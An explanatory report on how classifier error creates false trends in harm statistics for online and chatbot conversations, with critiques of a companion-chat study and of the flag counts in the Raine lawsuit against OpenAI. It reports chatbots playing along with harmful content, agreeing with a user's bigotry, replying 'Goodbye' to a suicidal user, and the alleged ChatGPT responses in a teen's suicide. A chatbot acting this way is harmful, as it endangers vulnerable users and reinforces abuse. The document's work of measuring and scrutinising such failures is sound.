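Adventure stories often take a while to reach the fighting, so a classifier that flags sword fights will flag more messages late in a role-play, even if nobody is in more danger. If the flags are meant to measure real harm, this is structured error, because the false flags are more common late in the conversation. Counting conversations with at least one flag adds another problem, since a longer conversation has more chances to collect a false flag.

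Score drift can also produce a rise, if the company updates the classifier partway through the period. A change in the mix of conversations can do the same, and is harder to notice. Suppose an app has 900 short chats of 10 messages each and 100 role-plays of 50 messages each, with flag rates that stay at 2% and 12% throughout. Across all conversations, the flag rate for the first ten messages is 3%. From the eleventh message on, only the role-plays are left, so the rate rises to 12%, although no conversation got worse.

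The same effect can hide a real rise. Yue and Vance analysed conversations from Gab, a lightly moderated social network, in which people had labelled the hate speech. Across all the posts, the share labelled as hate speech fell by 1.95 percentage points with each level of reply, but within the same conversation it rose by 5.67 points per level. Longer conversations in this collection were less hateful, which lowered the overall figure for deep replies.

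Over months or years, the mix of people and platforms can change too. In Avalle and colleagues' data, 1% of comments on Reddit's science forum were toxic, compared with 19% in the news section of Voat, a site that advertised free speech. A collection that gained Voat threads over time would become more toxic even if nobody on either site behaved differently. *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021) also found less toxicity in conversations where more of the participants followed one another.

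Finally, a platform's rules affect which messages remain to be counted. Facebook removes hate speech, while Gab allows anything that the US Constitution protects. If a platform stopped deleting abusive comments, its flag rate would rise even if people posted the same things as before.

### Longer threads on social media

Avalle and colleagues found that threads with more comments had a higher share of toxic comments in almost all of their 25 datasets. When they divided long threads into equal segments, the toxic share stayed mostly stable from beginning to end, so the rise with length does not show that conversations deteriorate. The toxic share also had no general relationship with the time between a thread's first and last comments.

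So the long threads seem to have been more toxic throughout, perhaps because of their subjects. In four datasets where the researchers could estimate some commenters' political leanings, longer threads had a wider spread of opinion.

Besides changing the cut-off and the classifier, they ran several other checks. In one, they shuffled the toxic labels at random among the comments, and the rising trend nearly always disappeared. This makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out systematic errors by the classifier. If a classifier wrongly flagged more comments in long threads, shuffling would remove that false trend too.

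The researchers also checked how missed insults would affect the trends on Usenet, a discussion system whose posts in the study go back to 1989. Perspective was trained mostly on recent text, so it might miss older insults. The researchers relabelled a random share of the non-toxic posts as toxic and recalculated the trends, which were sensitive to small error rates in only one of the four Usenet datasets. But choosing posts at random spreads the errors evenly over threads of every length, so the test can't show what would happen if Perspective missed more insults in short threads than in long ones.

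### How "you" created a false trend

Yue and Vance tested whether language models would find the same trends as people. They used 1.25 million comments from news sites, most of which were labelled by four crowd workers each. The workers saw each comment without the one it replied to. A comment counted as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic. Yue and Vance compared seven language models and seven older classifiers, using two cut-offs for each older classifier, for a total of 14 classifier settings.

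Reply depth is 0 for the comment that opens a thread, 1 for a reply to it, and so on. Toxicity fell by 0.12 percentage points per level according to the human labels, but rose by 0.93 points per level according to Claude Haiku 5.5's labels. Over five levels, the rise in Claude's labels adds up to 4.7 points, in a collection where only 7.6% of comments are toxic.

The cause was mostly the word "you", along with forms such as "your" and "yourself". These are the shares of non-toxic comments that Haiku and a single human rater wrongly called toxic:

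| Second-person words in the comment | Haiku | One human rater |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12% | 6% |
| Four or more | 51% | 10% |

People say "you" more often when answering someone. Among the non-toxic comments, 23% of those opening a thread contained a word such as "you", compared with 61% of those six or more replies down. Haiku therefore made more mistakes deeper in the thread.

To test whether the word "you" was itself responsible, Yue and Vance replaced it with "they" in 24,116 comments and had Haiku label them again. Haiku had labeled "I recommend you also read this awesome article" toxic, but not the version with "they". The replacement removed 67% of the gap between Haiku's trend and the human trend, and all of it when Yue and Vance compared only comments from the same thread.

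The evidence mostly suggests that Haiku was not detecting real rudeness that the raters had missed. Even among comments in which no rater had found anything toxic, Haiku flagged 8.3% of those without a second-person word and 42.9% of those with four or more. A separate group of raters, who could read the comment being answered, also found no rise with depth.

Giving Haiku that earlier comment made its false rise larger, as did telling it that addressing someone directly is not in itself toxic. Letting it reason at length before answering roughly doubled its measured rise. A researcher might reasonably have expected any of these changes to help.

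The older classifiers had no comparable upward bias, but structured error in one of them, IMSYPP, exaggerated a fall in toxicity. With its usual settings, IMSYPP showed toxicity falling by 0.81 points per level, almost seven times the fall in the human labels.

### The mathematics of a false trend

The trend here is the slope of the straight line that best fits toxicity against depth. Each comment has a weight:

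w = (its depth − the average depth) / (the sum of all squared differences from the average depth)

Deep comments have positive weights, shallow ones have negative weights, and all the weights add up to zero. The true trend is the sum of the weights of the toxic comments, and the measured trend is the sum of the weights of the flagged ones. Yue and Vance prove that

measured trend = (recall − false-positive rate) × true trend + F + T

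where

F = the sum, over harmless comments, of w × (flag − false-positive rate)

T = the sum, over toxic comments, of w × (flag − recall)

and "flag" is 1 for a flagged comment and 0 for any other. F is positive if false positives become more common with depth, and T is positive if the classifier catches a larger share of the toxic comments with depth.

If errors don't depend on depth, F and T are zero on average, and the measured trend is the true trend multiplied by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate. This difference is between 0 and 1 for any classifier that flags toxic comments more often than harmless ones, so such errors make a trend look smaller, but only F and T can create or reverse one.

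Yue and Vance illustrate this with a case in which the truth is flat. Suppose that 10% of comments are toxic at every depth from 0 to 6, and that the classifier always catches 80% of them. It wrongly flags 5% of harmless comments at depth 0, and one percentage point more at each further level. With 1,000 comments at each depth, the results are:

| Depth | Toxic comments flagged | Harmless comments flagged | Flag rate |
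|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 12.5% |
| 3 | 80 of 100 | 72 of 900 | 15.2% |
| 6 | 80 of 100 | 99 of 900 | 17.9% |

The flag rate rises by 0.9 points per level, although toxicity stays constant. Recall is also constant, so the whole rise comes from false positives.

For Haiku on the news comments, recall was 65% and the false-positive rate was 19%, so the first term of the formula is 0.46 × −0.12, or about −0.06. F was 0.94 and T was 0.04. The three terms add up to Haiku's 0.93, apart from rounding.

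### Checks that miss structured error

Haiku flagged 22% of comments, about three times as many as the human raters. Matching the two rates, by counting only Haiku's highest-rated comments as flagged, reduced its false rise but didn't remove it. On a 5% sample of the collection, the gap between its trend and the human one shrank from 1.19 points per level to 0.39.

Matching sets only the number of flags. Harmless comments full of "you" still ranked too high, so they were flagged in place of toxic comments. The gap remained at every flag rate the researchers tried, from 2% to 30%. At the matched rate, the false rise was larger for Claude Sonnet (0.49), smaller for four other models (0.18 to 0.26) and indistinguishable from zero for Google's Gemma.

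**High agreement with human labels.** Measures such as kappa depend on how many mistakes a classifier makes, regardless of the depth at which they occur. In the example where the true rate is flat, the classifier makes 504 false positives over the seven depths, and its kappa is 0.58. If those mistakes were spread evenly, 72 at each depth, kappa would still be 0.58, but the flag rate would be 15.2% at every depth.

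Even a classifier with a very high kappa can show the wrong trend. On the news comments, a classifier with a kappa of 0.9 and the same flag rate as the raters could show any trend from a fall of 1.30 points per level to a rise of 1.65. Showing Haiku eight labelled examples raised its kappa from 0.25 to 0.27 but made its false rise worse.

Agreement with human labels is still useful in practice. In these tests, classifiers with a kappa of at least 0.6 never reversed the direction of a trend, and never made a trend statistically significant when it wasn't significant in the human labels. But several of the classifiers that did best on the news comments had been trained partly on labels from the same raters, an advantage they wouldn't have on a new collection.

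**Correcting for error rates.** The textbook correction divides the trend by the difference between recall and the false-positive rate, both measured on a random sample. This undoes the shrinking caused by errors that are unrelated to depth, but it also enlarges F and T, because the divisor is below 1. Haiku's rise of 0.93 became 2.02, even further from the human figure of −0.12. The correction moved the result away from the human one in 56% of 441 combinations of classifier, dataset and statistic.

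The problem is using a single false-positive rate for every depth. In the example where the true rate is the same at every depth, a researcher could measure the false-positive rate at each one. The Rogan–Gladen formula would then give (12.5 − 5) / (80 − 5), or 10%, at depth 0 and (17.9 − 11) / (80 − 11), also 10%, at depth 6.

Collecting more comments doesn't help either. In samples of 10,000 comments, Haiku and the human labels led to different conclusions about the trend 70% of the time. In samples of 100,000, the conclusions always differed, because a larger sample makes a false trend statistically significant too.

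The human labels also support the direction of Avalle and colleagues' finding that longer threads are more toxic, at least on these news sites, but the effect is small. The toxic share rose by 0.15 points each time the length of a thread doubled, and by 0.32 points each time the number of comments under an article doubled. By Haiku's labels, it rose by 1.93 points each time thread length doubled, nearly 13 times the human figure, and this inflated trend easily passed the shuffling test.

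Detoxify and IMSYPP, the two classifiers that Avalle and colleagues had used as checks, both showed a rise with the number of comments under an article. At their usual cut-offs, IMSYPP's rise was ten times Detoxify's, because IMSYPP flagged 37.3% of comments and Detoxify flagged 3.8%. When each classifier flagged as many comments as the human raters did, both rises came close to the rise in the raters' labels. They did so only because two kinds of error happened to cancel. Errors unrelated to the number of comments reduced the rise by 0.16 points for Detoxify and 0.19 for IMSYPP, while false positives that were more common under articles with more comments added back 0.17 and 0.21.

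### Toxic replies to toxic comments

A related claim is that toxicity is contagious. By the human labels, a reply to a toxic comment was 2.39 times as likely to be toxic as a reply to a non-toxic one. The ratio was 1.80 by Haiku's labels and above 2.39 for 12 of the 14 classifier settings. Detoxify with a cut-off of 0.6 gave 3.44.

Haiku's ratio is low because Haiku flags so many comments. If the raters' votes are used to flag the same number, the human ratio falls to 1.60, which is lower than Haiku's. The human ratio also drops, to 1.63, with one rater per comment instead of all of them, because individual disagreements weaken the association.

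Context had opposite effects on people and models. On one set of replies, the ratio was 2.48 for raters who saw only the reply and 3.36 for raters who also saw the comment it answered. For Haiku, adding the comment lowered the ratio from 1.46 to 1.24. Haiku was slightly less likely to flag a toxic reply when the comment before it was also toxic, as though the reply seemed mild by comparison.

None of these ratios shows that one toxic comment causes another. About a third of the association in the human labels (36% of the logarithm of the ratio) came from differences between articles, probably because some articles attract more abuse.

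### Chatbot dialogues

Yue and Vance also tested Haiku on 5,784 dialogues between crowd workers and chatbots, in which people had labelled 39% of the turns unsafe. Haiku flagged safe turns just as often with a second-person word as without one. Even if these words had made a difference, they would probably have had little effect on the trend, because safe turns addressed the other party about as often at the start of a dialogue as later on.

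The false rise in news comments is therefore not evidence that rising flag rates in companion chats are false. But Haiku also got the trend wrong in these dialogues. The unsafe share was flat by its labels but grew by 1.02 percentage points per turn by the human labels.

Part of that gap may arise because Haiku was asked about toxicity, while the people judged whether a turn was acceptable. When the researchers asked Haiku about acceptability and showed it the previous turn, its trend was 0.52 points per turn, about half the human figure. Nearly all of these dialogues had 14 turns, so they are weak evidence about companion chats that run to hundreds of messages. Classifiers could also make other errors that follow the structure of those chats, such as flagging fight scenes that come late in a story.

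### Correcting a trend with human labels

The remedy is to have people label a random sample and use their labels to correct the classifier, separately for each part of the collection. In the companion app from the start of this section, the flag rate was 4% in the first half of conversations and 7% in the second. Suppose people label 500 random messages from each half, without knowing which half a message comes from:

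| | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate over all messages | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Flagged in the sample | 20 of 500 | 35 of 500 |
| Harmful in the sample, by human labels | 15 of 500 | 16 of 500 |
| Correction | −1.0 points | −3.8 points |
| Corrected rate | 3.0% | 3.2% |

The rise shrinks from 3 points to 0.2. If people disagreed with the classifier on 11 messages from the first half and 25 from the second, the margin of error would be about 2.3 points either way. A thousand labels would then be enough to rule out the classifier's 3-point rise, but not to tell a small rise from none.

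Yue and Vance's method, Threadsafe, applies the same idea to a trend over many depths. A statistical model uses the classifier's scores and each comment's place in the thread to predict p, the probability that people would call the comment toxic. People then label a random sample in which comment i has a known chance π of being chosen. The estimate is

trend = Σ w × p (over all comments) + Σ w × (label − p) / π (over the labelled comments)

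where "label" is 1 for toxic and 0 for non-toxic. If a comment had a 1 in 50 chance of being chosen, the model's error on it counts 50 times, to stand in for the comments that nobody labelled. On average, the second sum equals the model's total error, so the estimate is unbiased however poor the predictions are. Poor predictions only make the margin of error wider.

Comments needn't all have the same chance of being chosen. Threadsafe is more likely to choose comments whose labels are hard to predict and comments that are much shallower or deeper than average, which affect the slope most. It uses a tenth of the labels on a first sample and the rest in four rounds, improving the model before each round.

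Because people had already labelled every comment in the collection, the researchers could simulate this process and compare the estimates with the right answer. Their 95% intervals contained it about 95% of the time. On the news comments, the typical margin of error for the depth trend was:

| Human labels | Margin, in points per level |
|---|---|
| 250 | ±1.34 |
| 1,000 | ±0.54 |
| 8,000 | ±0.16 |

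Haiku's trend differs from the human one by 1.05 points per level, so about 1,000 human labels are enough to reject it. Even 8,000 aren't enough to tell whether toxicity falls slightly with depth or stays the same. Testing contagion takes more labels, because people have to judge both a reply and the comment it answers. Detecting a classifier's error in the contagion ratio on news comments usually took 8,000 to 16,000 labels, and in six of 14 tests even 16,000 were too few.

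The labellers also have to apply the same standard and see the same amount of context throughout. In the set of replies rated by two groups, raters who saw only the reply called 7.2% toxic, compared with 1.2% for those who also saw the comment being answered. If a researcher showed labellers the previous message in June's chats but not in January's, the human labels could themselves create a false trend.

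Human labels can't correct for a change in who is using an app. If thousands of new users joined in spring, a correctly measured rise in harmful messages between January and June might come entirely from them. The researcher would need to compare the same users in both months and check whether the app's rules had changed in between. Similarly, to find out whether conversations get worse as they go on, the researcher should compare early and late messages from the same conversations.

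## A study of spikes in companion chats

In *Illusions of Intimacy*, Chu, Gerard and colleagues (2025) scored tens of thousands of real conversations between people and companion chatbots. They report that 26.78% contain "extremely harmful content", defined as a message scoring above 0.5. They conclude that users start most of it and that chatbots actively reinforce it.

The scores support these conclusions only if a score above 0.5 identifies harmful content and writing that content is harmful conduct. Whoever wrote the first spike must have started the harmful talk, and a high-scoring reply must encourage more of it. Conclusions about companion chat in general also require that the conversations resemble ordinary use and that a monthly rise in spikes comes from a change in behaviour.

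### From screenshots to scores

Users posted the conversations between January 2022 and December 2023 on nine Reddit forums about apps such as Character.AI and Replika. Of the 107,033 images on the forums, 39,554 were screenshots of chats. A language model that can read images transcribed the messages and labelled the speaker of each. This produced 216,345 messages, an average of 5.47 per screenshot, and chatbots wrote about 55% of them.

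Three people checked the transcription of 200 screenshots. The text was correct 99% of the time, the order of messages 93%, and the speaker 89%, so about one message in nine may be attributed to the wrong speaker.

Chu and colleagues then ran OpenAI's moderation endpoint on the messages and used its scores for self-harm, sexual content, violence and harassment. If the 26.78% applies to all the screenshots, about 10,600 of them contain at least one spike, so at least 4.9% of all messages are spikes.

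The choice of unit affects comparisons. In *sharetrawl*, the collection of publicly shared chats, OpenAI's endpoint flagged 2.79% of 1.43 million messages. Comparing that figure with 26.78% would make the rate for companion chats look nearly ten times as high. Per message, the rate could be as little as 1.8 times as high, and part of that difference could come from *sharetrawl*'s use of OpenAI's own "flagged" field instead of a cut-off of 0.5.

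### Harmful content and harmful conduct

The best reasons to trust the spikes come from OpenAI, which says its scores are calibrated and reports accuracy figures that are highest for sexual content and violence.

But calling every spike "extremely harmful" confuses the classifier's confidence with the severity of the harm. The paper's example of a chatbot message flagged for harassment begins, "I had a feeling that I was talking to a weird crazy person". Another flagged message threatens someone with execution unless they work in the fields. Some others are far worse, including one telling someone to kill themselves and a sexual fantasy about a mother and her young son.

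The paper doesn't report that anyone read a sample of the spikes to judge how severe they were. Its appendix gives more detail about the first spikes, but only at a cut-off of 0.5. The paper links to code and data. If these include the raw scores, it would be easy to recount the spikes at 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9.

Chu and colleagues warn that the classifier may have inherited biases from its training data, for example against some dialects. They don't discuss fiction among their limitations, although it probably accounts for many of the spikes. In their topic analysis, they found that users often gave role-play commands and that chatbots often narrated actions. The violence in one of their examples of a harmful message is fictional. A user announces that he has murdered the chatbot's entire family, and the chatbot calls him a monster.

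They could reply to this objection that fictional abuse can still affect people. They argue that if a chatbot accepts cruelty again and again, users may become less inhibited about being cruel to other people. This could be true even if every scene in the collection were a game. Testing it would require following users over time to see how they treat others, which screenshots can't show.

### Checking the first-spike table

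For each category, Chu and colleagues found the first message in each screenshot that scored above 0.5, the first spike, and recorded who wrote it. Each cell below gives the number of first spikes by users, then the number by chatbots. The totals are sums of the published counts.

| Position in the screenshot | Self-harm | Sexual | Violence | Harassment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 1 | 48 / 14 | 674 / 383 | 662 / 623 | 827 / 679 |
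| Message 2 | 61 / 27 | 295 / 458 | 395 / 597 | 529 / 780 |
| Message 3 | 22 / 23 | 190 / 272 | 259 / 482 | 373 / 613 |
| Message 4 | 33 / 6 | 109 / 149 | 160 / 207 | 218 / 267 |
| Total | 164 / 70 | 1,268 / 1,262 | 1,476 / 1,909 | 1,947 / 2,339 |

The paper says that users "overwhelmingly initiate harmful dialogue" and "outpace chatbots across all harm categories". That is true of message 1, though for violence users lead by only 662 to 623. A fair coin tossed 1,285 times would give a gap at least that large between heads and tails more than a quarter of the time.

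Across all four messages, self-harm is the only category in which users have clearly more first spikes than chatbots. The counts for sexual content are almost equal, and chatbots have 29% more first spikes than users for violence and 20% more for harassment.

The table stops at message 4, but the appendix gives combined counts for users and chatbots up to message 6. For violence, chatbots lead by 433 first spikes by message 4. Messages 5 and 6 add 408, so chatbots would still lead even if users had written all of them. For harassment, messages 5 and 6 add 594 first spikes. Users would need to have written at least 494 of these (83%) to take the lead, but they wrote only 45% of the first spikes at message 4.

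Chu and colleagues acknowledge that chatbots match or exceed users in later messages, and take this as a sign that the chatbots are reacting. But when the first spike in a category is at message 2, the screenshot contains no earlier spike of that kind for the chatbot to react to. The chatbot may have been reacting to something milder, or to a spike in another category.

These totals don't show that chatbots are mainly responsible either, because chatbots wrote more of the messages. Users wrote about 45% of all messages, and they wrote 45% of the first spikes for harassment, 44% for violence, 50% for sexual content and 70% for self-harm. Except for self-harm, each side's share of the first spikes is close to its share of the messages. This adjustment is rough because the mix of speakers may differ between the top of a screenshot and the rest of it.

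The emotion scores have a similar problem. The paper says that users cross the 0.5 cut-off first for seven of eight emotions, but its own table shows users leading for five of the eight at message 1 and chatbots leading for all eight over the first four messages combined.

### Who began it

The first spike gives some information about who began. If a user's spike comes before the chatbot's, the chatbot's later message can't have caused it. But this only works if the record starts at the beginning of the conversation, and a screenshot usually starts wherever the user chose to crop it.

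Of the users' 1,268 first spikes for sexual content, 674 (53%) are in the top message of the screenshot, so anything that came before them isn't visible. If a chatbot spent ten messages describing two characters undressing, and the user then wrote something explicit and posted a screenshot starting from that line, she would appear in the table as having started it. For sexual content, violence and harassment, users lead only at message 1, so the claim that they usually begin depends on messages with no visible context before them.

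Even a complete conversation could be misleading. On Character.AI, users create the chatbots and write their opening greetings. If a greeting describes a kidnapping, the first spike is counted as the chatbot's, but a user wrote the greeting, and another user may have picked the character because of it.

A chatbot's unwanted advance can also score below 0.5. If the user then swears at the chatbot to make it stop, her message may be the first spike. Users complain about such advances on Reddit as well as in the Replika reviews. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026) describes users who were surprised or annoyed at how easily chatbots turn a role-play sexual, including one who posted a screenshot of a chatbot describing coercive sex. *Technically Love* (2026) reports similar complaints about chatbots that suddenly became explicit. Both studies also found users who wanted more sexual content. Either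 the chatbot or the user may therefore start the sexual content, but we can't tell from complaints how often each does.

Wrong speaker labels also add uncertainty. If the errors are random, they pull the counts for users and chatbots closer together, so the users' real lead at message 1 may be larger than the measured one. If the errors are concentrated in apps with an unusual layout, they could bias the comparison in either direction.

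Chu and colleagues say that users may also adapt to chatbots, and that longer exchanges might show more influence in both directions. Longer exchanges would help, but someone would still have to judge what each message did. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, offer a way to do this. They studied conversations with Replika and classified the chatbot's role by how far it initiated the harm and how involved it was. According to Tech Policy Press' *New Research Sheds Light on AI Companions*, the four roles are:

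- **Perpetrator:** the chatbot produces the harmful content itself.
- **Instigator:** it sets off harmful behaviour without carrying it out.
- **Facilitator:** it actively supports something harmful that the user began.
- **Enabler:** it encourages or endorses the user's harmful behaviour.

In one of Chu and colleagues' examples, a user says it is funny to laugh at minorities and the chatbot replies, "I totally agree." The reply makes the chatbot an enabler, but it would probably score close to zero on its own. First spikes would record at most the user's message.

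### Matching, escalation and reinforcement

Chu and colleagues ran several tests of how chatbots respond to harmful messages. In the most important one, they found the first user message in each dialogue that scored above 0.5 in a category, then compared the score of the chatbot's reply with the average score of all chatbot messages for that category. They treated a score above this average as escalation and one below it as deflection. In every category, the replies scored significantly higher than average.

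We should expect this result even if chatbots never escalate anything, because the reply is usually about the same subject as the message it answers. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's messages are everyday chat with an average violence score of 0.02, and the other 5% are fight scenes with an average of 0.50. Its overall average is then 0.044. Now a user writes, "I press my knife to the guard's ribs", which scores 0.82. Here are three possible replies, with invented scores:

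| The chatbot's reply | Violence score | Effect on the scene |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the knife down. You can still walk away." | 0.31 | Calms it |
| "The guard grabs your wrist and you both hit the floor." | 0.79 | Keeps it at about the same level |
| "He turns the knife on you and drives it into your stomach." | 0.96 | Makes it worse |

All three, including the attempt to stop the fight, are far above 0.044. A chatbot that always gave the first reply would count as escalating by this test.

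The other tests don't separate escalation from a shared subject either:

Within dialogues, the average scores for users and chatbots didn't differ significantly for harassment or sexual content, and chatbots' averages were slightly lower for self-harm and violence. If chatbots consistently amplified what users wrote, their averages should be higher than users'.

A regression estimated that when the score of a user's message rises from 0 to 1, the score of the chatbot's reply rises by 0.21 for sexual content, 0.17 for violence, 0.12 for harassment and 0.05 for self-harm. These slopes are all statistically significant but far below 1. They make it hard to argue that chatbots usually go further than users, but they don't prove that chatbots calm things down, because noise in the scores could make the slopes too small.

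Cosine similarity compares two lists of scores and equals 1 if the scores are in the same proportions. The average between users' messages and chatbots' replies was 0.62, and the paper tests whether that is above zero, although the cosine similarity of two lists of positive numbers is always positive. The measure also does not depend on how high the scores are. If a user's message scores 0.8 for violence and 0.4 for harassment and the reply scores 0.2 and 0.1, the similarity is 1.

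Users' and chatbots' scores rose and fell more similarly in real dialogues than when the researchers randomly paired users and chatbots from different dialogues. This is good evidence that the two sides are related, but some of the similarity could come from their shared topic. A better test would match pairs by topic, for example by pairing a user from one dialogue about a sword fight with a chatbot from another.

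To isolate escalation, researchers would have to compare many replies to the same scene. They could save a role-play through the user's line about the knife and have the chatbot continue it many times. Raters who didn't know the study's purpose could score the severity of the user's line and of each reply. If the replies were usually more severe than the line, the chatbot would be escalating.

Reinforcement is a separate question because it concerns what the user does next. Chu and colleagues' tests after a spike stop at the chatbot's reply, so they don't measure it. The researchers could randomly give some users the calming reply and others the reply that continues the fight, then compare each group's next few messages. If the second group became more violent, the reply would have caused it.

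### How often chatbots played along

Chu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to sort chatbots' replies to user spikes into five types: playing along or flirting, scolding or retaliating, refusing politely or with humour, saying they don't know, and giving no coherent answer. They adapted these types from Cercas Curry and Rieser's 2018 work on how conversational systems respond to sexual harassment.

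GPT-4.1's classifications of the replies are better evidence of encouragement than the scores, because they describe what each reply does. It classified roughly 60% to 70% of the replies to sexual and violent spikes as playing along, and about 45% of the replies to harassment. Refusals were rare. They were most common in replies to self-harm, at about 12%, and another 27% of those replies were incoherent or didn't answer.

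But the labels are unreliable. Two people labelled 100 random replies, and the model's accuracy against their labels was 61.3%. If the model labelled 65% of replies "playing along" and about 39% of all its labels were wrong, the true share could be anywhere from 26% to 96%, depending on which labels were wrong. The errors probably cancel out to some extent, so the true share is likely to be well inside that range. Narrowing the range would require knowing how often the model mislabelled each type as each of the others.

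(The 61.3% can't be a share of exactly 100 replies. Perhaps the calculation left out the replies on which the two people disagreed.)

Even with better labels, the category itself would still be a problem, because the five types don't distinguish a chatbot that joins in a game from one that encourages a user who means it. A voice assistant shouldn't flirt back when someone insults it, but a chatbot that plays a pirate is meant to play along when a user starts a sword fight.

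### The conversations people post

Unlike surveys, screenshots record what people and chatbots wrote to each other without relying on memory. They also give researchers access to private chats on a scale that would otherwise be very difficult to get. But people choose what to post, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that their collection "overrepresents extreme or boundary-pushing exchanges" and that their results describe publicly shared logs, not the full range of conversations.

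The effect could be large. The sharing ratio in the table below is how many times more likely people are to post a stretch of chat if it contains a spike. Dividing the odds of a spike among shared screenshots by this ratio gives the odds among all stretches of similar length.

| Sharing ratio | Stretches of chat with a spike |
|---|---|
| 18 | 2% |
| 3 | 11% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 42% |

All four rows are consistent with the 26.78% in the collection. Nobody knows the real ratio, and it may be below 1 for some kinds of content. *Me and My Bot* (2026) found that fewer than 8% of relational posts in companion forums were mainly about sexual role-play, while companionship and romance each had about six times as many. The paper suggests that forum rules or embarrassment may keep sexual content out of public posts. People might therefore post the funniest insults and keep sexual scenes private,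 which would make harassment look more common than it is and sexual content less common.

Some evidence suggests that people post flagged chats because they are funny. When Chu and colleagues grouped the comments on such posts into topics, humour and entertainment was the largest theme, with 25% of the topics. They interpret this as a sign that the community treats toxic behaviour as normal. It may also help explain why people posted these screenshots, since an outrageous reply makes a more entertaining post than a polite change of subject. If so, the measured share of replies that play along is probably too high as well.

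The choice of forums matters too. Three of the nine are for users who want explicit or unfiltered chat, as their names make clear, and they supplied about 9% of the images.

Zhang and colleagues' figure of 29.3% measures something different from the 26.78%, so it doesn't independently confirm it, though the two are close. Zhang and colleagues counted only harmful behaviour by the chatbot, used people as well as AI to identify it, and included misinformation and privacy violations. Their excerpts also came from Reddit screenshots, all from Replika's main forum, so they have the same selection problem. They too say that the excerpts don't cover the full range of daily use.

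### The rise in 2023

Chu and colleagues report that users' first spikes for sexual content and violence rose sharply from early 2023, and that harassment followed soon after. Chatbots' first spikes rose in parallel. The best evidence for a real change is that the researchers used the same cut-off throughout and adjusted for the number of dialogues. A classifier update is also unlikely to explain the rise, because OpenAI released this classifier after all the conversations had taken place.

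The mix of apps is a more plausible explanation. Activity on the main Replika forum was stable, but the Character.AI forum grew rapidly in late 2022 and eventually supplied 57% of the images. If 4% of Replika screenshots and 8% of Character.AI screenshots always had a first spike for violence, the overall rate would rise from 4.4% to 7.2% as Character.AI's share of the screenshots grew from 10% to 80%. Users' and chatbots' rates could easily rise together, as they did in the study, because both would come from the same growing forum.

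Companies were also changing what their chatbots would say. Replika restricted sexual features in early 2023, and in one post in *Technically Love*, a user asks whether a filter has become stricter that month. A new filter can change both the chats and why people post them. Users may share old explicit scenes in protest or show off ways around the restriction. Plotting each forum separately would be a simple first check.

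The size of the rise is also hard to work out. The paper shows it only in a graph, with an axis from 0 to 0.05. But chatbots' first spikes for harassment in the first four messages alone make up 5.9% of the 39,554 screenshots. If the overall share is 5.9%, the monthly shares can't all be below 5%, so the graph presumably uses a different count or denominator.

Chu and colleagues say they focused on aggregate trends to reduce noise. This helps with random errors, but combining the forums can make a change in their mix look like a change in behaviour.

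### What the study establishes

The study shows that OpenAI's classifier scores at least one message above 0.5 in about a quarter of these screenshots, and that both users and chatbots write such messages. The two sides' scores also tend to rise and fall together. A filter for companion apps that checked only the user's messages would probably miss much of what the classifier flags.

Some individual examples are stronger evidence than the percentages. In one, the chatbot replies "Goodbye" to a user who writes that he isn't worth saving, that nobody would miss him and that he will try to end his life when he gets home that night.

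A single genuine example is enough to show that a chatbot can fail this badly, even if the chats people post are unusual. The user might have been testing the chatbot, but it had no way to distinguish a test from a sincere message, and the reply would be dangerous for anyone who meant what they wrote.

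## Reading the flags in one person's history

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT since September 2024, at first for homework and later to talk about wanting to die. His parents are suing OpenAI, and their case cites a count of the messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged.

### The Raine record

The family's lawyers give the count in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*. They allege that OpenAI's system flagged 377 messages for self-harm, and that the flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to over 20 a week by April 2025. They also say that 181 of the messages scored above 50% and 23 above 90%, which gives this breakdown:

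| Score for self-harm | Flagged messages | Share of all flags |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or below | 196 | 52% |
| Above 50%, up to 90% | 158 | 42% |
| Above 90% | 23 | 6% |

More than half of the flagged messages scored 50% or less, so the system's own cut-off was evidently below 0.5.

The complaint's account of the flags doesn't identify who wrote the messages. According to Edelson PC, Adam mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. Because the classifier can flag a chatbot's refusal, some of the 377 flagged messages may be replies in which ChatGPT urged him to get help.

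The rise in flags may also reflect Adam's heavier use of ChatGPT. The lawyers say he went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. If "chats" means messages, that is roughly 250 a week at first and 2,100 a week at the end, so two or three flags a week and then 20 a week would both be about 1% of his messages. The flags therefore don't show that a growing share of his conversation was about self-harm. His own words are much clearer evidence that he was getting worse. In December he told ChatGPT that the thought of suicide was calming, and by late March he was describing attempts.

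On the morning he died, Adam sent ChatGPT a photograph of a noose. ChatGPT, which had the rest of the conversation as context, replied, "I know what you're asking." According to the complaint, OpenAI's moderation endpoint scored the photograph 0% for self-harm, so no cut-off would have caught it, and anyone reading Adam's messages from highest score to lowest would have reached the most alarming one last.

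OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the court filing, in which OpenAI called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chats shows ChatGPT did not cause it. OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he first used it.

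OpenAI had already acknowledged some general failures in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the parents sued. It said that ChatGPT had sometimes let through content it should have blocked, usually because "the classifier underestimates the severity of what it's seeing". The company said it was adjusting its cut-offs and that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The statement doesn't mention Adam, so it isn't an admission about his messages.

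A judge has since grouped the Raines' suit with similar ones, 13 in all, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). By July 2026 there were about two dozen suits, and the families' lawyers expected at least 50, Swift (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*. The families were still in court at the start of December 2026, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*.

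### Four claims about one record

People might use the flags to argue that the messages concerned self-harm, that Adam was at risk, that OpenAI knew or could have known, or that ChatGPT contributed to his death. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

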